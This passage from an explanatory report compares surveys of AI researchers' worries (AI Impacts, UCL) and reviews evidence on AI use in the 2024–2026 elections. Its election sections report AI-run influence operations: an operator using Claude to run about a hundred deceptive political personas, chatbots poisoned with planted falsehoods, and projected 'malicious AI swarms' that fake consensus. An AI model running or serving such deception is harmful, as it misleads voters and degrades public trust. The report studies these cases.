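Grace takes the other side, arguing that the various concerns together make a general case for caution. This is plausible for measures that address both kinds of danger. For example, a company that must test a model before release can check for discrimination and dangerous capabilities in the same tests. The survey also offers a little evidence for this view, because half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example about reducing bias, and it made no significant difference to how much priority they wanted society to give such research.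 If they had seen bias and extinction as competing concerns, the example might have raised or lowered that priority. But one extra example in a list of four or five is a weak test.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. Concern about immediate harms was high to begin with, so it could have fallen substantially.

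The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people less concerned about present harms, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only free week on extinction has no time left for discrimination. The experiments also measured what people reported soon after reading a few headlines, not what they would think after years of such coverage. To test whether attention to extinction displaces institutions' work on present harms, researchers would have to follow hearings, grants and regulators' budgets over time.

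## 2024: what researchers name when they are given no list

In 2023, researchers could rate only the eleven scenarios that AI Impacts had chosen. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk came up in about 3% of answers. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up two and a half to three times as often.

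O'Donovan and colleagues published the survey in March 2026 and presented the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is an accurate count of one category, but how well it reflects researchers' fears depends on how the team defined the categories.

### How the team collected and sorted the answers

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so O'Donovan and colleagues compiled a list from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. The list had 165,226 authors of papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 and sent two reminders, but offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

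The team analysed responses from 4,260 people in 92 countries, a quarter of whom worked in the United States. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men. This group is broader than the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Still, three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

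A total of 3,718 people wrote an answer in the empty text box. The team first tried software that sorts texts into topics, found it unhelpful, and read the answers themselves. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and applied them to all the answers, giving up to three categories to an answer that raised several worries.

Karanam was the main coder and spent a summer reading the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes, but argues that people who know the debates can notice distinctions that software might miss. That is plausible, though O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often a second reader would have picked the same code.

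The table gives the four most frequent codes and all those that bear on persuasion or on loss of control.

| Code | Share of answers | What the team put there |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI that spreads false or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI that replaces workers |
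| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | AI used to influence or control people |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |
| Fraud | 0.9% | Scams and deception |
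| Indistinguishability | 0.7% | Difficulty in telling AI content from human content |

About 70 people named manipulation, compared with about 125 who named existential risk, although 79% of the researchers in the 2023 survey had called the manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern. The coding partly explains the low count for manipulation. The team coded one response about fake news and videos "influencing people e.g. in how to vote" as misinformation and another, "Large-scale political manipulation", as manipulation, though the two respondents may have had the same worry.

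### What happens when the categories are merged

The four codes about deceiving or influencing people (misinformation, manipulation, fraud and indistinguishability) add up to 12.3%. The four about AI becoming very powerful or escaping human control (existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment) add up to 10.4%. Grouping the same answers this way narrows the gap from 8.8% versus 3.4% to 12.3% versus 10.4%.

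These sums may be too high, because an answer with two codes from the same group counts twice. The shares in the full table add up to about 137%, so the average answer had about 1.4 codes. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, while the separate shares add up to 26.8%. Adding the shares therefore overstated that group by about two percentage points. With the same proportion of overlap, deception and influence would come to about 11% and powerful AI to a little under 10%.

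The overlap could easily be larger for powerful AI, since someone who writes about human extinction may well mention control in the same sentence. If every answer in the group also mentioned alignment and control, the group's true share would be only 4.0%. The published table doesn't show how large the overlap is.

Not everything in the group is about catastrophe, either. The sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which doesn't express alarm. The sample answer for alignment and control is about using AI for increasingly high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could apply to AI used in a bank or a hospital. Counting only existential risk and disempowerment would give 4.4% at most. Adding the codes for unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and too little human oversight of decisions (1.9%)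 to the whole group would bring it to 13.9%.

The size of the first group depends just as much on which codes are included. The team coded poor performance separately (4.0%), but its sample answer for that code, about AI that "can very confidently convey wrong information", also describes misinformation. Adding that code and the one for low-quality mass content (1.1%) brings the first group to 17.4%.

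The "only 3%" figure covers answers under just one of several related labels. Karanam herself cautions that it "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. O'Donovan and colleagues are still right about the main point, since at least 86% of the answers were about something else even with the most lenient grouping. But merging the categories undermines the idea that researchers worry far more about false information than about AI getting out of control.

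The two largest codes, malicious use and misuse, are a greater problem than the merging. Together they cover up to a fifth of all answers, and Karanam reports that few of these respondents said what kind of use they had in mind. One wrote, "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", which could refer to a propagandist, a thief or somebody building a biological weapon. Among the few who were more specific, one respondent in the malicious-use group explicitly ruled out fear of a rogue superintelligence and was worried about armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations". Deception and influence would clearly come first if even a quarter of the vague answers were about propaganda, and the survey would look much more alarming if a quarter were about weapons of mass destruction.

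### The same researchers with a list

Another question in the survey did include a list. Respondents selected the ways, if any, in which they thought AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. They chose disinformation most often, followed by the use of people's data without consent and then cybercrime.

O'Donovan and colleagues took the list from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics so they could compare the two groups. Both groups had the same top three, but the researchers put reduced social interaction fourth, while the public put worse customer service fourth. The list was evidently written to cover everyday life, so it is poor evidence on how researchers compare disinformation with extinction. Respondents also only had to say that AI *could* have each effect, so they could tick disinformation without being very worried about it.

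Disinformation came first when researchers were given a list, but misinformation came third when they answered an open question. The two categories ahead of it are so broad that they probably include some misinformation.

### AI Impacts asks again in December 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, about five months after the UCL survey closed, and published the results in September 2026. It invited researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023 and UCL had 4,260 in the summer of 2024, so *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is wrong to describe the December survey as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

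The concern ratings had hardly moved, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern, October 2023 | The same, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups, authoritarian control, inequality (three scenarios) | 71–73% | 69–72% |
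| AI systems with the wrong goals (two scenarios) | at least a third | 43% and 46% |

If about half of the respondents saw this question, as in 2023, the three-point drop for false information could be due to chance. The order is the same, with false information still first.

The answers about extinction seem to have changed more. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the 2023 median had been close to the boundary between the 5% and 10% answers. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. Researchers had probably become somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median overstates the change.

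In the two surveys of 2024, researchers were far more likely to express concern about a danger on a list than to name it themselves, and the gap was wider for manipulation than for runaway AI. On AI Impacts' list, 77% were concerned about manipulation, while 1.9% named it in UCL's open text box, where they could name only one thing. For the two scenarios in which an AI has the wrong goals, the shares on the list were 43% and 46%, while the closest UCL codes, existential risk and alignment, had 3.4% and 4.0%. The share on the list was therefore about 40 times the share in the text box for manipulation, and 11 to 14 times for runaway AI.

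### Why a top worry is not a probability

The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. Like the 2023 concern ratings, it doesn't measure how probable researchers think extinction is, or how many of them take it seriously. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 10% but was virtually certain that AI would put many people out of work within a few years, they might all name jobs as their greatest worry. Existential risk would then score 0% on the open question, although the median probability of extinction would be 10%.

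Researchers who name extinction also don't necessarily think it likely. One who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still name it because nothing else would be as bad. As in the 2019 crime ranking, the answers only compare dangers with one another.

Some tension remains between the two surveys, though. In December 2024, 26% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more. Someone who believes this seems unlikely to name privacy or hype as their greatest worry about AI. Yet at most 10.4% of UCL's respondents mentioned anything in the broad category of powerful AI, and some of those answers were mild.

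Differences between the samples may account for some of the gap, because UCL reached many people who apply AI in other fields. Some respondents may also have taken "AI" to mean the chatbots of 2024 and answered with those in mind. Others may have feared a slow loss of human power but written about greedy companies, which the UCL team coded as power concentration or profit motives. In the AI Impacts survey, people may have given probabilities only because they were asked to, and many of those numbers may have little to do with what they actually fear. A survey could test this by asking the same people both questions in random order, but neither of these two did.

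### The exchange over method

The two teams have criticised each other in writing. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as experts with privileged access to the relevant knowledge and asks them to forecast. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey. They think asking for the probability of extinction reveals very little about the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' opinions, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

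The last complaint is unfair to the 2023 survey, because a large group of respondents also rated eleven scenarios, most of them about everyday or political harms. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace published in October 2025, adds that half of the respondents were asked about such risks before any question mentioned extinction. The probabilities respondents gave also ranged very widely, which made their disagreement visible.

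The complaint about forecasting is stronger, and Grace concedes much of it. She writes that the estimates are rough and that respondents contradict themselves when the question changes. She defends asking anyway, because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and even an unreliable guess of 5% or 10% refutes this. She also argues that making policy always means betting on the future, so governments will rely on somebody's guesses whether or not anyone writes them down. This is a good argument for asking researchers whether they are worried, but it gives much less reason to care whether the median is 5% or 10%.

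Grace argues that the UCL survey, though 53% larger than hers, was worse in most respects that matter. She says its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and that the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. She adds that the team was not transparent about how it chose the survey population and appears to have excluded 20% of completed questionnaires.

The two response rates are calculated differently. Her 15% counts everybody who answered at least one question, as a share of the email addresses that worked. The 4% counts only the responses that UCL analysed, as a share of everybody on its mailing list. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everybody who started. The table uses all invited addresses as the base to make the surveys as comparable as possible.

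| Stage | UCL, June–July 2024 | AI Impacts, October 2023 | AI Impacts, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 2,778 (13.8%) | 2,052 (10.3%) |
| Completed | 5,318 (5.3%) | about 2,640 (13.2%) | not reported |
| Analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) | 1,580 (8.0%) |

AI Impacts counts a person as having started its survey if they answered at least one question. On that basis, its 2023 response rate was about 1.8 times UCL's, and its completion rate was about 2.5 times UCL's. Grace is right that hers was higher, but comparing 15% with 4% exaggerates the difference. By December 2024, the gap between the two surveys was even smaller.

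The criticism about exclusions also looks weaker now, because UCL and AI Impacts both had legitimate reasons to drop responses. UCL dropped 1,058 of its 5,318 completed questionnaires (20%). O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, so the rest had presumably not done so. In its next survey, AI Impacts dropped 472 of 2,052 responses (23%) because it had invited those people by mistake.

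The March 2026 paper answers the complaint about transparency reasonably well by naming the four arXiv categories, the dates and the number of authors. It describes its approach as "purposive, convenience sampling", so it claims less for its sample than it could for a random draw from a complete list of AI researchers.

Grace's remaining objection is the serious one. AI Impacts paid its respondents, kept the invitation vague and compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. UCL did not pay and reports no such comparison in its paper, although it acknowledges that volunteers are unlikely to represent the whole field. More than 95% of the people on its list either did not finish the questionnaire or finished it but were not counted in the results. Nobody knows whether researchers who care about the social effects of AI were more willing to help a department that studies science and society.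 If they were, the survey would overstate worries about misuse, bias and corporate power.

AI Impacts may lose respondents for the opposite reason. In its 2024 survey, it sent people who declined to take part a link to explain why, and only twelve did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow down AI and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Two people are too few to support an estimate, but their objections are similar to the UCL team's own.

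The two sides disagree less on substance than their criticisms suggest. Grace writes in the FAQ that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than human extinction, which is what UCL found. O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to her FAQ as an interesting response.

### Who worries about what

The best predictor of existential worry in the UCL survey was whether respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The team did not define AGI, which usually means a system about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

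Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the top worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This makes sense because people who expect machines to match humans in general ability have to consider what those machines might do, while people who think this may never happen are more likely to be annoyed by repeated promises of it.

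But the belief that AGI is inevitable explains only a small part of what people worry about. About 95% of those who held it still named a concern other than existential risk. They were more likely than non-believers to name privacy (5% against 2%), so the two groups don't divide simply into people worried about the future and people worried about the present. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the group in which existential worry is most common includes many of the enthusiasts.

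O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The open answers fit this description, but half of the same people agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is harder to reconcile with it. Perhaps they aren't worried now because they expect AGI to arrive late or to be manageable. A late arrival would fit with a smaller survey that the team cites, in which 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

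Karanam reports that researchers in universities and industry were about equally likely to name existential risk. Those in industry were somewhat more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%). Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). AI Impacts surveyed few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Neither survey therefore provides much evidence about what the people closest to those systems worry about.

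Researchers in all these surveys were far more hopeful about AI than the public, whatever worried them most. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups still wanted more regulation. In their own survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, but only 57% of the British public had said so the year before.

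Researchers can hold this kind of optimism and still be seriously worried. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bao and colleagues that surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. AI Impacts found a similar mixture in December 2024. 72% of its respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but 34% said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, while 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the current one.

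## 2024 to 2026: what AI did in elections

Like researchers, the World Economic Forum put false information first. Its press release *Global Risks 2024*, published on 10 January 2024, named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest short-term risks facing the world. Elections soon tested this concern, as nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. For the 2026 US midterms, campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements. By then there was plenty of evidence that people used AI in elections, but hardly any that it had changed a result.

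### The warning from Davos

The World Economic Forum surveys its own network of people in business, universities, government and civil society, so most respondents are well-connected generalists rather than AI specialists. For its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), it collected responses from 4 September to 9 October 2023 and kept 1,490. Of these respondents, 1,312 rated the likely impact of global risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and the next ten, and the Forum ranked 34 risks by their average scores. It repeated the exercise for the *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) and the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

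| Edition | Answers collected | Misinformation and disinformation, next two years | Adverse outcomes of AI, next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | September–October 2023 | 1st | 29th |
| January 2025 | September–October 2024 | 1st | 31st |
| January 2026 | August–September 2025 | 2nd | 30th |

Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes tariffs and sanctions, rose eight places in 2026 after a year of trade disputes and replaced false information in first place. The change does not necessarily mean respondents were less worried about false information. That category includes false content made without AI, so its high rank is only partly a judgement about AI.

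In the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, adverse outcomes of AI stayed near the bottom of the two-year list, but in the 2026 edition they ranked fifth on the ten-year list, just behind false information. The Forum suggests that respondents saw these outcomes as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as disinformation and war.

### What monitors found in 2024

An AI-made fake can change an election only if people see it and some change their opinion or vote. Monitors have learned a good deal about who used AI, less about who saw the content, and very little about what viewers did in response.

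Before the British general election of July 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so the final number could be higher. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the institute then confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British campaign, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. The institute found far more in the US presidential campaign but still considered the volume moderate, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of its findings by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

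Sam Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI meaningfully affected election results in 2024. AI fakes were rare compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed them often already agreed with the message. This does not show that AI had no effect, because counting viral incidents would not reveal a shift of one percentage point, which can decide a close race.

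For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in 2024 elections. They judged that half of the cases (39) were not attempts to deceive. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently only wanted to improve their material. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

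Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of producing something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases, four of which were financial scams, with an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert. Each estimate was at most a few hundred dollars. They also point out that people were already producing effective fakes without AI. One was a recording of Kamala Harris, slowed down to make her sound drunk or ill. Another was a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi with the word "not" cut out, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documents false claims, found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI fakes in the 2024 US election.

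The cost estimate covers only one copy of each item. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI's advantage to come from volume and tailoring. At $300 each, ten thousand tailored versions of a video would cost $3 million without AI. But the makers of the best-known fakes of 2024 produced one item and sent it to everyone, so AI saved them very little.

| Case in 2024 | Use of AI | Audience | Effect on opinions or votes |
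|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call in President Biden's voice telling people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary | Cloned voice | Voters received the call | Unclear |
| Pictures implying that Taylor Swift and her fans supported Donald Trump | Many were AI images, but at least two were real photographs | Trump shared them on his social network | No measurement |
| Parody video of Kamala Harris | AI-generated deepfake | Viral, with a peak after Elon Musk shared it | Probably reinforced existing views |
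| Facebook pages with links to the Russian state, aimed at British voters | Xenophobic AI images | No figure | No conclusive evidence |

PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the audio for the fake Biden call in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine, and nobody repeated the tactic on a comparable scale. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call achieved much, since listeners would have had to believe that the president was personally phoning them to discourage them from voting.

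The Turing Institute also traced how three well-known American deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris parody belonged to prominent right-leaning figures, and none looked automated. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during an attempt to assassinate Trump. The ten most influential accounts that shared it included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation, all of which were trying to warn people that it was false.

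In one survey, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This seems to contradict the institute's cautious conclusion, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some may have meant only that a fake made them angrier with a politician they already disliked.

### The argument that the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023, before most of these elections, that people were exaggerating the effect of AI on misinformation. In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers as an example of how widespread the fear of AI misinformation had become.

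Kapoor and Narayanan point out that false content was never scarce. AI makes it cheaper to produce, but a propagandist still has to get people to look at it, and people have limited time. They argue that an extra million false posts mostly compete for attention with the false posts already there. They add that the people who seek out such posts are mainly committed partisans, who want material that fits what they believe. These partisans will accept a crude fake, and their opponents will reject even a realistic one, so making fakes more realistic gains the propagandist little.

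Even a message that reaches undecided voters usually does little. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal impact. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, neither turnout nor opinions of the candidates changed detectably.

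People tend to overestimate how gullible others are. An analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at recognising false news, and that they err more often by doubting true news than by believing false news.

This is a strong case against expecting deepfakes to swing a presidential election, but it is weaker for other contests. Most voters in an American general election know which party they prefer, but Stockwell notes that they may be more open-minded in local races, which fewer fact-checkers watch. Small effects also matter when the result is close. If a fake moved one voter in 400 from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by half a percentage point, and few studies could detect that change. The advertising experiments also tested one-way messages, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's objections.

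*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another explanation for the small number of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter a candidate, because hidden attacks carried legal risks and could damage their reputations. In Indonesia, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with cute AI cartoons. If this restraint kept deception down in 2024, it could disappear when penalties weaken or creators are in another country, though limits on people's attention would still apply.

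Simon and Altay also think the alarm distracts people from other threats to democracy, such as rules that keep citizens from voting and the intimidation of election officials. As with the similar complaint about extinction warnings, nobody has shown that the attention reduced work on other problems.

### What the counts may miss

A database of known cases might miss a good covert operation, especially one that used text, which is harder to recognise as AI-made than a face-swapped video. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covered a longer period, had only 133 entries. Secret campaigns may well have existed, but to change an election they would have had to reach very many people without anyone tracing the messages back to them, and a campaign becomes harder to hide as it reaches more people.

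Polls suggest that exposure is much wider than the counts of viral cases imply. The think tank Demos surveyed more than 2,000 British voters in the month before the May 2026 local elections, and 30% said they had seen AI-made content about a candidate or politician (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*). The true figure could be higher or lower, because some people must have mistaken real footage for a fake, and the most convincing fakes would have escaped them. The 30% also covers all AI-made content, including joke videos as well as attempts to deceive.

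Another reply is that AI damages elections slowly, by making people unsure what to believe. Stockwell reports that some users were unsure whether online election material was authentic. When Biden announced on television that he was withdrawing from the 2024 race, people claimed the address was fake, citing the colour of his skin. In Britain, a real parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked edited, so internet users claimed he did not exist and then abused him online. As Brundage and colleagues had predicted, such doubts also give people an excuse to disown genuine recordings, an effect called the "liar's dividend".

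These examples don't show that AI has reduced trust overall, because trust in the media was falling for other reasons and nobody has separated AI's contribution from theirs. Stockwell thinks exaggerated warnings about AI are partly to blame for the confusion, since people who expect fakes everywhere start to see them in ordinary footage.

Some harms do not depend on changing votes. During the British campaign, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom said it distressed them. Stockwell warns that more cases could discourage women from standing for office. A study of vote shares would not detect this effect, because women who decided not to stand would not be on the ballot.

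### Disclosed operations and coordinated personas

The tools have also improved since 2024. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes new kinds of misuse in the 2025 elections, including attempts to lower turnout and fakes that are harder to debunk. Poisoned chatbots repeat falsehoods that somebody planted in the material they draw on. This partly avoids the problem of getting people's attention, because the falsehoods reach people who are already looking for an answer.

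AI companies can sometimes observe an influence operation directly, because the operators type their instructions into the companies' products. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run about a hundred political personas on Facebook and X. The operator used Claude to write the personas' posts and to decide when they should like, share or comment on other people's. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral, and Anthropic did not measure whether they changed anyone's views.

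In October 2026, OpenAI described a more old-fashioned scheme, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets published some of the stories. This partly solved the problem of reaching an audience, since established outlets already have readers who trust them. It is unknown how many people read the stories or whether they believed them.

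In the last weeks before the midterms, videos on X attacked two Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had targeted Harris in 2024. He did so because the accounts sharing the videos had also shared the network's earlier material. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated or altered both videos, though he called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake". X removed the original posts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

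Hundreds of shares are very few in states with millions of voters. The clearest victim was Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's, whose name and picture appeared beside claims she had never made. The US government also seems to have been less forthcoming than in earlier campaigns, when its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly identified some Russian videos. This time the agency did not respond to the Associated Press.

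A 2026 paper in *Science* warns of a more ambitious threat, "malicious AI swarms", which are large groups of AI-controlled personas that coordinate with one another. Each persona could have its own history and way of writing, join real discussions and adjust its message according to how people respond. *Weaponising AI*, from King's College London, describes a similar threat, an "always-on influence pipeline", and says it is already nearly possible to run one at scale.

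Swarms could weaken Simon and Altay's argument because they would do more than add to the supply of false content. Simon and Altay write that people accept surprising facts partly because the sources they trust agree with one another, and a swarm could fake that agreement. Someone who ignores one stranger's opinion about a candidate might take notice when forty apparent neighbours share it.

Still, the personas would have to earn that trust. Simon and Altay cite research in which repeating a claim stopped making it more believable once people distrusted the source. Early signs of the technique appeared in 2024, when one campaign used AI software to create fake profiles on X that liked and reposted each other's messages. This makes a post look popular but doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. In Anthropic's case, the personas also approached real users. The case shows that one operator can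 run such a network, but not that the network persuades people.

### The US midterms of 3 November 2026

By 2026, the caution that *Generative Propaganda* had described was much less visible in American campaigns. By early October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The project considered the $137 million figure almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports the project's later estimate of at least $187 million. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans.

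The October figures work out to about $620,000 per advertisement. Making a short video with AI costs far less than that, so campaigns presumably spent most of the money on airtime. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this, since AI had made the advertisements cheap to produce but campaigns still had to pay heavily to show them to voters.

Many of the advertisements were obviously absurd. One by the Republican Mike Rogers showed Abdul El-Sayed, his opponent in the Michigan Senate race, hiding with other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse marked "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Another showed El-Sayed laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America", which viewers could more easily mistake for real footage. About 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising, but not all required a disclaimer.

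Campaigns certainly used AI, and they spent enough that millions of people very likely saw the results. The effect on votes is less certain. KPBS said in a headline that the advertisements didn't sway voters, and its article cited strategists' opinions and the defeat of many candidates the advertisements promoted. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the absurdity put people off and that true stories told by real people work better. He may be right, but a candidate who lost by four points with AI advertisements might have lost by five without them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar places or groups of voters that did and did not see the advertisements, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

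Warnings about elections continued even though 2024 had not been the "first AI election" that people had predicted. A month before the 2026 vote, The Fulcrum published *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). After the vote, a Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 nobody would be able to tell AI advertisements from traditional ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had listed similar predictions from 2019, 2023 and 2024, none of which came true. That record is a reason to doubt the latest prediction, but the tools have improved and far more campaigns now use them.

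Voters also encountered AI when they looked up information. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a service that monitors language models' output about candidates and recommends ways to change it, and a conservative organisation has published research on which sources the models cite.

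Whether chatbots help or harm voters depends on the answers they give. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who took part, reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made pictures, audio or video, even their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that using chatbots improved people's knowledge of four political issues about as much as searching the internet did.

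## 2025 and 2026: experiments on how well chatbots persuade

Election monitors rarely know how people would have voted without seeing AI content. Experimenters can estimate this because they randomly choose who talks to a chatbot. About 100,000 people took part in the main experiments published in 2025 and 2026. A conversation of about ten minutes typically moved opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. Much of the effect was gone within weeks. When one team advertised such conversations to the public, fewer than one person in a hundred took part.

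### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Some then chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group does something neutral, such as chatting about a non-political topic. Everybody then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages after the conversation. If both groups start at 40, and the group that heard the arguments ends at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved two points without hearing any argument. Some researchers contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

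A ten-point effect is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by ten points, or a fifth of the group may have moved by fifty. Somebody who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement and will probably vote as before.

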